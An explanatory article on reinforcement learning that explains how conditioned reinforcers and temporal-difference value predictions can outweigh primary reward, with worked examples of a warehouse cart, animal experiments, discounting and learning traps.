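# Primary and conditioned reinforcers in reinforcement learning: why reward does not always correct learned value

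## Primary reward, conditioned reinforcers and value predictions

In reinforcement learning, an agent (an animal, a person or a computer program) tries actions, receives rewards and penalties, and comes to repeat whatever brought it more reward. Psychologists began studying this process in animals in the late nineteenth century, and computer scientists later built algorithms based on it. Two kinds of event can strengthen an agent's behaviour. A primary reinforcer, or primary reward, is an outcome that counts as reward without any learning, such as food for a hungry rat or the points a game-playing program receives for a win. A conditioned reinforcer strengthens behaviour only because the agent has learned that it predicts primary reward, as most dogs have learned that the rattle of a food bowl predicts food.

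A cue's learned attraction and the reward it came from usually go together, but the attraction can outlast the reward. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) describes an experiment that shows this (Parkinson et al., 2005). Rats first learned that a cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then gave them the sugar water together with lithium chloride, a chemical that makes rats ill, so that the drink lost its appeal. The rats still pressed a lever that produced only the cue.

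Those rats gave up only effort, but a simple program can also pass up reward. For example, a program might steer a cart through a simulated warehouse. At one junction, the cart can pick up a small parcel worth 1 point, which ends the run, or turn into a corridor with a green lamp at the entrance. For a long time, a parcel worth 10 points lay at the far end of that corridor. Someone has since removed it, but the lamp is still on, and the cart keeps driving past the small parcel towards the lamp.

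Reward is the cart's only outside source of information about what is good. Each trip down the empty corridor yields zero points where the program predicted ten, which should lower the prediction. The prediction often does fall quickly, but sometimes it doesn't, which is puzzling if every prediction of reward comes from reward in the first place.

### The basic terms

In the cart example, a state is the agent's situation at a given moment, such as "at the junction, lamp on". An action is a move the agent can make in that state, here picking up the small parcel or turning. A policy is the rule that selects an action in each state, and the cart's policy at the junction is to turn towards the lamp. The reward function assigns a number to what happens on each move, with 1 for the small parcel, 10 for the large one and 0 for driving.

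*Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology* (Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths, 2020) describes the usual mathematical framework, the Markov decision process, which assumes that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The cart example fits this assumption poorly, because the state "at the junction, lamp on" is the same before and after somebody removes the large parcel. The program therefore makes the same prediction for two different situations.

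An agent that took the largest reward on offer at every move could do badly over a whole run, as Subramanian and colleagues note. What it should maximise is the total over many moves, and most methods count later rewards for less than earlier ones. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is the number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less. A reward one move later counts γ times as much as the same reward now, two moves later γ² times as much, and so on. The value of a state *s* under a given policy is the expected discounted total:

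V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here r₀ is the reward on the present move, r₁ is the reward on the next, and E is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the large parcel is still in place. The cart turns into the corridor (0 points), drives to the end (0 points) and picks up the parcel (10 points). The total is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10, or 8.1, which is more than the 1 point for the small parcel at the junction. With γ at 0.3, the same trip is worth only 0.9, so the cart should take the small parcel.

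The formula defines the value a perfect forecaster would compute. The agent has only an estimate learned from experience, called a value prediction, and in practice "value" usually means this estimate. Very often it is also a cached value, which is a number stored from past experience that the agent uses without working out again what will follow.

Many learning programs have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts value. The critic's predictions supply the signal from which the actor learns. If the predicted value rises when the cart turns towards the lamp, the actor becomes more likely to make that turn next time, even though the turn has not yet led to a parcel.

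### From Pavlov's dogs to money

The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov found that dogs, which salivate at food, would also salivate at the sound of a metronome once it had regularly come just before food. An assistant then showed a black square to a dog trained this way and sounded the metronome afterwards, without giving any food. Within ten trials, the dog salivated at the square. Psychologists call this second-order conditioning.

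Pavlov also found that the learned response dies away when the cue is presented repeatedly without food. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) lists this result, called extinction, among the basic laws of conditioning. Extinction is the usual way learned value is corrected, so any account of a cue that keeps its influence has to explain why extinction did not remove it.

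A salivating dog is predicting food, but its salivation doesn't affect whether the food arrives. Conditioned reinforcement also involves actions. Edward Thorndike, who timed cats escaping from puzzle boxes, proposed that animals repeat actions with pleasant results and drop those with unpleasant ones. B. F. Skinner continued this work using a chamber with a lever and a food dispenser, where a rat could press as often as it liked and the experimenter decided what each press would produce. Conditioned reinforcement shows up most plainly in this kind of apparatus. In the standard procedure, as Rigoli describes it, a rat sees a neutral cue, such as a light, followed by food. Later it finds a lever that turns on the cue but delivers no food. The rat presses repeatedly, so the cue is now reinforcing an action by itself.

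Tokens and money are everyday examples of conditioned reinforcers. An animal will keep working for inedible tokens that it can exchange for food, and people work for banknotes, which are worth having only for what they buy. Money is also a case where learned value is corrected well. Someone who tries to spend a note that the central bank has withdrawn finds out when the first shop refuses it, and will not go out of their way to collect more.

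Parkinson's rats learned more slowly, according to Rigoli, because they had come to seek the cue for its own sake rather than as a means to food. On this view, conditioning changes the reward function itself. But a cached value would produce the same lever-pressing. The illness accompanied the sugar water and never the cue, so the rats had no occasion to lower the value they had stored for the cue. The result alone doesn't settle which account is right. The difference matters in practice because an outdated prediction should fade after enough presses that bring no food, whereas a change to the reward function need not.

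### Carrying the vocabulary over to programs

In a program, the output of the reward function has the same role as food. A programmer may write the function by hand, as with the cart's points, or a separate model may compute it after training on people's judgements of good and bad results. In both cases the output is primary because it counts as reward without any learning by the agent. A reward function that designers use in training in place of the one they intend is called a proxy reward, and it is still primary for the agent. Any state to which the critic has learned to assign a high value can also reinforce the actions that lead there, as the lamp does.

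An animal's rewards change with its needs, but its learned values don't automatically change with them. Rigoli cites a 1992 experiment by Balleine in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. Balleine then let one group eat its fill and returned both groups to the lever, which no longer delivered anything. The full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones, because they had only ever eaten this food when hungry and their estimate of its value dated from then. When the lever did deliver food, the full rats stopped pressing after a few trials, because tasting the food while full corrected their estimate.

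Animals also appear to have more than one reward signal, whereas a typical reinforcement learning program receives one number per step. Subramanian and colleagues describe an experiment in which Murdoch and colleagues punished songbirds with strobe flashes and bursts of noise. The flashes taught the birds to avoid a place but did not affect their song, while the noise changed their song but not their choice of place. In people, innate rewards probably extend beyond bodily needs, since Rigoli finds good evidence of social motives and curiosity in very young children.

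Programs provide a cleaner test than rats of whether a learner is acting against its own interest. To show that a rat is doing so, an observer must first infer what the rat finds rewarding, mostly from its behaviour. With a program, the observer can look up the reward it received on every move and add it up.

### From checkers to dopamine

Marvin Minsky suggested in the 1950s that conditioned reinforcement might be useful in artificial learning systems. The first working program to use something like it had a different origin. Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* reported in 1959 that a computer could learn to play better checkers than the person who had programmed it, in 8 or 10 hours of machine play. The program was given the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter, but not how much weight each deserved or even whether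 it was good or bad. The result of a checkers game is known only at the end, so the program learned by adjusting its score for one position towards the score it computed further on. Subramanian and colleagues call this the earliest known use in artificial intelligence of temporal-difference learning, which learns from the gap between successive predictions.

Psychologists arrived at prediction errors separately. In the late 1960s Leon Kamin trained rats until one cue fully predicted an outcome, then added a second cue alongside it. The rats learned almost nothing about the newcomer, an effect known as blocking. Mere closeness in time was evidently not enough for learning; the outcome also had to be in some degree unexpected. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner put this into a formula in 1972. After each trial the prediction V changes by

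ΔV = α(R − V)

where R is the size of the outcome and α, the learning rate, is a fraction that sets how far one trial moves the prediction. If a tone already predicts an outcome of size 1, then R − V is zero, and a light that joins the tone gains nothing. If the outcome stops coming, R is 0 and V shrinks. With α at 0.2 it goes from 1 to 0.8, then 0.64, and after ten trials it stands at about 0.11. Under this rule a wrong prediction has nowhere to hide, provided the trials continue, because the rule compares it with the outcome itself.

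However, as Dudhabhate and Costa explain, the rule treated each trial as a single unit with no timing inside it, and it could not account for second-order conditioning, in which Pavlov's dog learned about the black square without food. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto solved both problems in the 1980s. Their agent learns at every moment from the temporal-difference (TD) error, which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. A metronome that predicts food can therefore raise the value of a square that precedes it. Updating one prediction towards a target that contains another is called bootstrapping. Its drawback is that the agent no longer checks each prediction against reward alone, and the prediction it checks against may be wrong too.

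In 1983, Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson also demonstrated the use of a critic in a program that had to balance a pole on a moving cart. The only outside signal came when the program failed, either because the pole fell or because the cart ran out of track. The critic learned which positions tended to come before failure, and changes in its predictions gave the actor feedback during the long stretches before a failure.

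In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared the TD error with recordings from midbrain neurons in macaques. These neurons release dopamine, a chemical messenger that researchers had already linked to reward. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons in those experiments fired more in response to an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted one, and less when an expected reward failed to come. They did not respond to a fully predicted reward. Later experiments supported a causal role for dopamine in learning. Dudhabhate and Costa single out one by Steinberg and colleagues, who stimulated dopamine neurons in rats with light and found that the animals then learned about a cue when blocking would normally have prevented it.

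Dopamine activity matches TD prediction errors well, but only partly. Dopamine neurons that project to different parts of the brain behave differently, and many do not track prediction errors. Even in the region where the fit is best, dopamine release climbs as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. The classical model rules this out, although Dudhabhate and Costa point to a modest amendment that would allow it. Perhaps the most informative finding about how reward relates to prediction is that these cells do not respond when an expected reward arrives. On the TD account, prediction errors drive learning, so reward can correct a prediction only where the agent's error signal registers a mismatch.

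### Justified and self-defeating override

An override occurs when a learned value outweighs an immediate primary reward, as when the cart drives past 1 point because it predicts more down the corridor. Overrides are not mistakes in themselves. An agent needs them to save, wait or travel, and the purpose of learning values is to make them possible. While the large parcel was still there, the cart gave up 1 point for something worth 8.1, and the override was justified because the prediction was correct.

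With the parcel gone, the cart gives up 1 point and gets nothing in return. This behaviour is self-defeating, meaning that it lowers the agent's long-run reward as measured by the agent's own primary reward function. If the warehouse's owner had carelessly set the points so that the cart earned more by circling than by delivering, circling would be bad for the owner but not self-defeating, because it would earn the cart more primary reward.

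The two cases are hard to tell apart because the state, the stored prediction of 8.1 and the turn that follows are the same in both. They differ in what is at the end of the corridor. An observer therefore cannot diagnose a self-defeating override from the choice alone, or from the fact that the agent passed up something good. The diagnosis depends on whether the rewards that actually follow, averaged over many runs, make up for the one forgone.

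Whether an override is justified depends on its average outcome, since even a justified one can end badly. If the large parcel is in place on nine mornings out of ten, the trip is worth 0.9 × 8.1, or about 7.3 points, on average, and the cart is right to make it even on the morning the parcel is missing. Some false predictions are also harmless. If somebody swapped the 10-point parcel for one worth 5, the cart would predict twice the corridor's actual value but would still be right to go there. The error leads the cart to a worse choice only if the parcel is worth less than about 1.23 points.

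The first few empty trips are also easy to explain, because the cart can detect the change only by making them. If each trip removed a fifth of the stored prediction, as the Rescorla–Wagner rule would with α = 0.2, ten trips would lower it from 8.1 to about 0.87. From then on the cart would stop for the small parcel, having lost only ten points in all. If the cart still turns towards the lamp after a thousand trips, something is preventing the zero rewards from lowering the lamp's stored value.

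## How temporal-difference learning weighs predicted reward against immediate reward

The cart's program revises one stored value after every move. The size of the revision depends on the TD error, usually written δ (delta):

δ = r + γV(next) − V(current)

Here r is the primary reward for the move, the current state is the one the agent has just left, and the next state is the one it has reached. The sum r + γV(next) is a new estimate of the current state's value. Subtracting the old estimate, V(current), gives how much better or worse the move turned out than the agent had predicted. When a move ends the run, V(next) is 0 because there is no further reward to predict.

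The critic then shifts the old value part of the way towards the new estimate:

V(current) ← V(current) + αδ

The arrow means "becomes", and α is the learning rate, as in the Rescorla–Wagner rule. The actor learns from the same δ. In a simple version it keeps a preference, H, for each action in each state, and it chooses actions with higher preferences more often. After each action it makes the change

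H(state, action) ← H(state, action) + βδ

where β is the actor's own learning rate. A positive δ makes the action more likely the next time the agent is in that state, and a negative δ makes it less likely.

δ includes the sum of reward and predicted reward, so an extra point of r has the same effect on the actor as an extra point of γV(next). This allows conditioned reinforcement, because even when r is zero, an action is strengthened if γV(next) is larger than V(current).

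Because the predicted value is subtracted from the reward, a reward can also make the action that earned it less likely. While the large parcel was in place, the junction had a value of 8.1 and the entrance to the corridor a value of 9. If the program tried picking up the small parcel, the run would end with 1 point, which is less than the program had come to predict. δ would be 1 + 0 − 8.1 = −7.1, and the cart would become much less likely to stop for that parcel again. Turning into the corridor would give a δ of 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0.

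O'Reilly's *Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C)*, a textbook chapter, contrasts actor-critic methods with REINFORCE, which reinforces actions according to the reward the agent later collected. In REINFORCE, a false prediction cannot replace later reward, but the reward totals vary a great deal from run to run, which makes the learning signal noisy.

### A chain of two states

A minimal example has two states, A and B. The agent starts in A, moves to B, and then moves to the end, where it receives a reward of 1. The values of both states start at 0, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5.

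In the first episode (one run from start to end), the move from A to B gives an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so the agent learns nothing from it. The move from B to the end gives an error of 1, which raises V(B) to 0.5. In the second episode, the move from A to B gives an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. That move brought no primary reward, so the whole error comes from the value of B that the agent learned in the first episode. The error still raises V(A) to 0.225, and an actor choosing between several moves in A would now be more likely to choose the one that leads to B.

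| Episode | δ from A to B | V(A) afterwards | δ from B to end | V(B) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.338 | 0.619 | 0.125 | 0.938 |
| 5 | 0.225 | 0.731 | 0.063 | 0.969 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.890 | 0.002 | 0.999 |

The values settle at 1 for B and 0.9 for A, where both errors are zero. *Computational reinforcement learning, reward (and punishment), and dopamine in psychiatric disorders* (Liebenow, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the same progression for a bell followed by a reward. The error first appears at the reward, then moves back over repeated trials to the bell, which is the earliest reliable predictor. If the experimenter then omits the reward, a negative error appears at the time it was due.

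That negative error takes time to reach the earlier states. Suppose the reward stops after the values have settled. On the first unrewarded run, V(A) does not change, because the error for the move from A to B is still 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0. The last move gives an error of −1, which lowers V(B) from 1 to 0.5. V(A) begins to fall on the second unrewarded run, when the error from A to B is −0.45. In a chain of ten states, the value of the first state would not change for nine unrewarded runs. The Rescorla–Wagner rule has no such lag because it treats the whole trial as one unit. Variants of TD learning that update several recent states at once shorten the lag considerably.

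### How the discount factor sets the weights

If no single reward is larger than 1, the best an agent can do is to collect 1 on every move for ever. The discounted total is then

1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1/(1 − γ)

which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. The TD error multiplies V(next) by γ, so the largest prediction that can compete with an immediate reward of 1 is 9 in one case and 99 in the other. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 looks like a small adjustment, but it makes the possible weight of prediction eleven times as great.

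If rewards are at most 1 and a program stores a separate value for each state, values that start at or below 1/(1 − γ) never exceed it. Each update moves a value towards the estimate r + γV(next), which is at most 1 + γ/(1 − γ) = 1/(1 − γ). When states share parameters, values can exceed this bound and grow without limit. Even when the bound holds, it is weak protection against false predictions. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 100, so a state that leads to no reward can still have a stored value of 99.

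The discount factor also determines how long an agent will wait for a larger reward. With γ at 0.9, an agent should pass up a reward of 1 for a reward of 2 if the larger one comes at most six moves later. With γ at 0.99, it should wait up to 68 moves.

Whether such a wait is sensible depends partly on what the discount factor is for. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) gives three interpretations. One is that the agent simply values reward more when it comes sooner. Another is that the task has a chance of 1 − γ of ending or changing at every step, so later rewards deserve less weight because the agent may never reach them. If the warehouse changes on one move in ten and the program runs with γ at 0.99, it will take long trips too readily, even if its predictions of what lies at the end of each corridor are correct today.

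In Jensen's remaining interpretation, γ is a technical device that makes learning less noisy. This fits the common practice of training a program with discounting and then scoring it without discounting. The cart with γ at 0.3 was right to take the small parcel by its own discounted measure, but that choice scores nine points less when rewards are not discounted. Whether an override is justified or self-defeating therefore depends on which total it is supposed to maximise.

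### Hyperbolic discounting and preference reversal

Discounting with a constant γ, which makes a reward of size A after a delay t worth Aγᵗ now, is known as exponential discounting. People and other animals usually discount differently. According to Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2014), in *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?*, a hyperbolic curve fits their choices better:

present value = A/(1 + kt)

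where k sets how steep the curve is. Value falls quickly over short delays and slowly over long ones. The steepness also varies with the kind of reward, and people discount food and water more steeply than money.

The two curves lead to different behaviour when a choice is still far away. An exponential discounter with a γ of 0.5 per month and a hyperbolic one with a k of 1 per month both value $15 in a month at $7.50, so both prefer $10 today. If both payments are delayed by a year, the exponential discounter multiplies their values by the same factor and still prefers the $10. The hyperbolic discounter values the $10 at 10/13, about $0.77, and the $15 at 15/14, about $1.07, so it plans to wait for the $15. Once the $10 is less than a month away, it switches to the $10, which economists call preference reversal.

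Replacing the exponential discount formula with the hyperbolic one is not enough to make TD learning produce a hyperbolic curve, because TD learning discounts one move at a time. With k at 1, the hyperbolic formula halves the value of a reward one step away. Halving the value on each of ten moves leaves 1/1024 of it, whereas applying the formula once to a delay of ten leaves 1/11. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009) found this in simulation in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*. Their single hyperbolic learner discounted hyperbolically when the delay was one long state, but exponentially when they split the same delay into ten short ones.

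They proposed instead that an animal contains many small learners, which they called micro-agents. Each one follows the ordinary TD rule with its own table of values and its own γ, picked at random between 0 and 1, and all of them vote on what to do. The average weight they give to a reward after a delay t is

∫₀¹ γᵗ dγ = 1/(1 + t)

which is the hyperbolic curve with k equal to 1. Kurth-Nelson and Redish tested the model on a task that experimenters use with animals. Two levers produce rewards of different sizes after different delays, and the experimenter looks for the delays at which the subject presses both levers equally often. Plotting one delay against the other gives a line whose slope is 1 for an exponential discounter and the ratio of the two rewards for a hyperbolic one. The simulated population produced the ratio. It did so over a chain of states only when each micro-agent had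 its own table; with one shared table, the population went back to discounting exponentially.

In this model, the population will abandon a plan it preferred a month earlier even if every micro-agent perfectly predicts future rewards, as discounted by its own γ. More experience of reward would not prevent this, since the predictions contain no error to correct. Unlike in the case of the cart, the immediate reward outweighs the predicted one.

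Hyperbolic discounting may explain less than its popularity suggests. Story and colleagues reviewed the research on health and concluded that when people act against their own intentions, the trigger is often a cue in their surroundings or a change in their motivational state. The hyperbolic formula includes only the size of a reward and its delay, so it doesn't explain why seeing a particular cue would change a person's choice. Story and colleagues explain this effect through habits built on cached values.

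### Reward fixes differences between values

Once learning has settled, the TD error in each state averages zero. For a simple case without chance, setting δ to 0 and rearranging gives

r = V(current) − γV(next)

A reward constrains only the difference between V(current) and γV(next), not either stored value alone. If V(next) is too high by e and V(current) is too high by γe, the two values still fit the reward perfectly.

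In the corridor example, the program stored values of 10 for the far end of the corridor, 9 for the entrance and 8.1 for the junction. After someone removes the large parcel, the turn into the corridor earns no points and gives an error of 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0. The drive to the far end also earns no points and gives an error of 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0. Both errors are zero because the program predicted points only on the last move. Only that move reveals the loss, with an error of 0 + 0 − 10 = −10. If the program fails to register that error or to store the correction, the junction's value will still be 8.1 after a thousand trips.

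Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, worked out the general relation. They distinguish the value error, which is the gap between a stored value and the true one, from the Bellman error, which is the average TD error with its sign reversed. The Bellman error is what a learner can measure. The value error is what matters for its choices, and the learner usually has no way to observe it. The two are related as follows:

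Bellman error(current) = value error(current) − γ × average value error(next)

When the values of neighbouring states are wrong in the same direction, their errors largely cancel in the Bellman error. With γ at 0.99, the Bellman error is only 0.01 if every stored value is 1 too high. It is 1 if every value is 100 too high, and its average size is also about 1 if each value is randomly 1 too high or 1 too low. An agent could not tell these last two cases apart by the size of its TD errors, although the value errors are a hundred times larger when every value is 100 too high. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, at this discount factor, an average absolute Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

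They also looked for the effect in simulated robots, using data recorded from the policy whose values they wanted to learn. Bellman residual minimisation adjusts the current and next values together to shrink the gap between them. Fitted Q-evaluation is closer to ordinary TD learning because it moves only the current value, towards a temporarily fixed target. On a task with a walking humanoid, Bellman residual minimisation reached a mean squared Bellman error of 1.11, against 45.58 for fitted Q-evaluation. But its predictions were off by 6 per cent of the average true value, compared with 2 per cent for fitted Q-evaluation.

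A small TD error does not prove that the learned values are right, but TD errors can still be a useful guide. When Fujimoto and colleagues compared value functions trained by the same method and evaluated them on data from the target policy, lower Bellman error correlated strongly with lower value error.

Without discounting, reward does not always determine the learned values. For example, if an agent walks forever around a ring of three rooms with no reward and γ = 1, the true value of every room is 0. But if all three stored values are 7, each step gives δ = 0 + 7 − 7 = 0, so the values never change. The same is true of any other constant. If the rooms start with different values, TD learning evens them out, and the level they reach depends on the starting values and the order of the updates.

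If one room also has a door that leads to a reward of 5 and ends the run, walking on gives an error of 0, while going through the door gives 5 + 0 − 7 = −2. The actor therefore learns to avoid the only reward available. Each use of the door also lowers the stored value of that room, so an agent that kept using it would eventually correct the mistake, but each use makes the next one less likely. A discount factor below 1 helps. With γ at 0.99, every step around the ring gives an error of −0.07, so the false value slowly decays toward zero even if the agent never uses the door.

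### When reward does fix the values

In the chain from A to B to the end, the values cannot drift in this way because the end is worth 0 by definition. The final reward therefore fixes V(B), and V(B) then fixes V(A). A task that never ends has no end state to fix the values, but discounting can fix them instead.

Suppose the average TD error is zero in every state. By the relation above, the value error in each state must then equal γ times the average value error in the states that follow it. Let e be the size of the largest value error in any state, ignoring sign. The average error in the following states cannot be larger than e, so e can be at most γe. When γ is less than 1, this is only possible if e is 0. The true values are therefore the only ones that make the average TD error zero in every state.

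If an agent recalculates every value once from the exact average of r + γV(next), the largest error shrinks to at most γ times its previous size, so repeated rounds bring the values closer to the correct ones. A high discount factor γ lets an agent plan far ahead, but false predictions can then take longer to correct. An initial error of 10 falls below 1 within 22 rounds when γ is 0.9, but this can take up to 230 rounds when γ is 0.99.

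These arguments rest on several assumptions. Each state must have its own entry in the table, so that correcting one value does not change another. The agent must keep returning to every state, because it can correct a state's value only by visiting it. The arguments used exact averages, but the agent learns from single outcomes, so its learning rate must become small enough for random variation to average out. The environment must also stay the same while the agent learns. *Don't Let Me Do That!*, a paper on how agents bind themselves in advance, includes this last condition in the usual guarantee of convergence.

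The values must also match the policy the agent is following. Jensen illustrates this with a small grid in which reaching the goal gives a reward of 50, falling off a cliff gives −100 and every other step gives −1. The squares along the cliff, even those close to the goal, have low values for an agent that moves at random, because it often falls, but high values for an agent that walks straight to the goal. Both sets of values are correct, but an agent that switched from moving at random to walking straight would have to learn its values again.

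Q-learning, a variant of TD learning, avoids this problem. It stores a value for each action in each state and updates it using the highest-valued next action, even if the agent takes a different one. Jensen cites Watkins and Dayan's 1992 proof that Q-learning finds the best policy, provided the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks towards zero. No real agent can try every action infinitely often, and a greedy agent, which always takes the action with the highest stored value, may try some actions rarely or never. When Jensen trained a greedy agent on the cliff grid, using state values rather than action values, it learned a good route to the goal but not the values of squares far from that route.

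### Learning chains of behaviour

Animals often have to carry out several unrewarded actions before they get any food. Biologists have tended to credit the more impressive sequences to instinct or to reasoning. Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016), in *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*, argue that conditioned reinforcement, with some help from inherited tendencies, may be enough for most species. In their model, each state has a primary value u, which evolution has set, and a conditioned value w, which the animal learns. Suppose the animal performs a behaviour B in state S and arrives in state S′. It then makes two updates:

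v(S, B) ← v(S, B) + αᵥ[u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S, B)]

w(S) ← w(S) + α_w[u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

v(S, B) is the learned value of the behaviour, and the animal usually but not always chooses the behaviour with the highest v. The two α's are learning rates. The second bracket is a TD error with γ equal to 1, so primary and conditioned value count equally. Instead of using a discount factor, Enquist and colleagues give neutral states, such as waiting, a small negative u, so delay lowers the total value. They also assume that every task ends, which rules out the ring of rooms.

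One of their simulations concerns self-control. The animal can take a reward of 1 immediately, or wait, for a reward of −0.2, and then take a reward of 5. At first it rarely waits, because waiting has not yet led to a reward. Occasionally it waits and then takes the large reward, and the state in between acquires conditioned value. That state then reinforces waiting, and the animal gradually stops taking the small reward. This override of immediate reward is justified, and the animal learns it without reasoning explicitly about the future.

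The mechanism can only work backwards from a reward that the animal has already found, and finding it may take a very long time. Enquist and colleagues calculate that an animal should need about 10,000 attempts to learn a task that requires four correct actions in a row from a repertoire of ten, if every mistake sends it back to the start. Animal trainers avoid this by teaching the last step first. Once that step is reliable, the state before it has conditioned value and can reinforce the step that leads to it, and so on back to the beginning. The learning time then grows in proportion to the length of the sequence instead of exponentially.

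Wild chimpanzees learn to crack nuts with stones without a trainer. They have to pick up a nut, place it on a stone, pick up a second stone, strike and eat. Field observers counted about 40 things that young chimpanzees do with nuts and stones, which makes roughly 100 million possible sequences of five. The simulated chimpanzee learned the right one in about 1,500 attempts. It had some advantages that observers had reported in real chimpanzees, since most mistakes carried no penalty and it occasionally got a nut that its mother had already opened. Enquist and colleagues note that 1,500 attempts would take about four years at one a day, and young chimpanzees become proficient at between three and a half and five years of age. The match is loose, because the number of attempts per day is a guess and the result depends on the learning rates. The simulation shows that conditioned reinforcement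 could be sufficient for learning the sequence, but not that chimpanzees actually learn this way.

The same model also explains a case where learning fails. In 1980 Cronin gave pigeons a choice between a red light and a green one. Pecking red led to food after about a minute, and pecking green led to no food. When a yellow light filled the delay after red and a blue light filled the delay after green, the pigeons learned to peck red about 95 per cent of the time. For another group, a peck at red produced yellow, then blue, then food, while a peck at green produced blue, then yellow, then no food.

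The pigeons then chose green about 90 per cent of the time, even though each peck at green gave them another blue light with no food after it, which should have lowered the value of blue. Enquist and colleagues explain this by assuming that the pigeons could not remember what had come before each light. A blue light that came before food and a blue light that followed a peck at green would then share a single stored value, which breaks the requirement that each state have its own entry. Blue gained conditioned value because it sometimes came just before food, and pecking green was the quickest way to make blue appear.

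## Predictions that experience does not test, or corrects too slowly

TD learning is guaranteed to find the true values if the agent keeps returning to every state. But the agent uses its stored values to choose where to go, so they also determine which values it tests. If the cart's program overvalues a corridor, the cart drives down it, finds less reward than predicted and lowers the value. If the value is too low, the cart avoids the corridor, so the error isn't corrected.

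Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a reward of 1 now and a cue with a stored value of 0.5. The cue's true value is 5, and γ is 0.9. A greedy agent compares 1 with 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and takes the reward. It never takes the cue, so it never gets a TD error that would correct the stored value, and it misses 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5 in discounted reward on every choice.

### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. They argued that learning alone could lead people and organisations to avoid risk and resist change, behaviour usually explained by character or culture. A risky option that is good on average will sometimes begin with a run of bad results, and a learner that gives up at that point never finds out that the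 option is good. This cannot happen with an option that gives the same reward every time.

Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that learners can develop a bias even if they only sample an option less after a bad start, rather than avoiding it completely. In his example, the payoffs vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The learner observes two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. An initial average of +1 is expected to shrink to about 0.17 after ten more payoffs, but one of −1 only to about −0.67 after one more. Across many learners, the final estimates average −0.141 instead of 0, and 58.7 per cent are negative, even though every learner reads every payoff correctly.

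Denrell proves the same result for a learner that follows the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Ideal Bayesian learners, who weight each observation correctly, are right on average, but most still end up too pessimistic. Their many small underestimates balance fewer, larger overestimates. The bias depends on the sampling policy, and it reverses if the learner samples options more when they start badly.

### Learning traps

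Evidence for the simplest form of the effect is mixed. Denrell reports good experimental support in individuals. Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, describe the version with a single uncertain option as surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory, but they found a clearer effect in a task whose outcomes did not depend on chance.

In one experiment, 101 people played a beekeeper collecting honey. The 16 kinds of cartoon bee differed in four features, such as the number of legs and the pattern on the body. Only two features mattered, and the quarter of bees with one combination of them were dangerous. Harvesting from friendly bees earned 2 cents, harvesting from dangerous ones cost 10 cents, and walking away earned nothing. Everyone met each kind of bee four times. One group found out whether a bee was dangerous only if they harvested, while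 the other group found out whether or not they harvested.

In a later test without feedback, the fully informed group chose correctly on 81.5 per cent of trials and the other group on 71.5 per cent. The second group's choices matched a rule based on a single feature 83 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for the fully informed group, so it was not simply guessing more. Someone following such a rule might avoid every bee with six legs when only the striped six-legged ones sting. They would never get stung, but they would miss a third of the friendly bees and never see the evidence against the rule. It was less clear whether the second group lost money, since the two groups' scores in the test did not differ significantly. A few people in the fully informed group had harvested from nearly every hive.

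Rich and Gureckis also simulated the task with a program that learns which features to attend to. The program fell into the trap when it received feedback only on the bees it approached, but it showed no lasting bias when it received the same amount of feedback on randomly chosen trials. The trap therefore arose because the program's beliefs influenced which bees it received feedback on.

The effect has held up well. In *The limits of learning* (2018), Rich and Gureckis reported that people fell into the trap despite several interventions that should have helped. FORRT's entry for the paper in a public register of replications lists two successful replications. In one, the groups differed by 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in the original.

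Li, Gureckis and Hayes (2021), in *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?*, compared two sets of payoffs. In one, people gained 1 point from approaching three quarters of the bees and lost 3 from approaching the rest. In the other, they lost 1 point from three quarters of the bees and gained 3 from the rest. Among people who saw only the results of their own choices, the odds of using the full rule rather than a one-feature rule were about eight times as high when losses were frequent. Li and colleagues suggest that losses make people pay closer attention. However, the same result would also follow from the asymmetry between high and low values. When most bees are bad, someone with a one-feature rule approaches too many bees instead of too few, and discovers the mistake by losing points.

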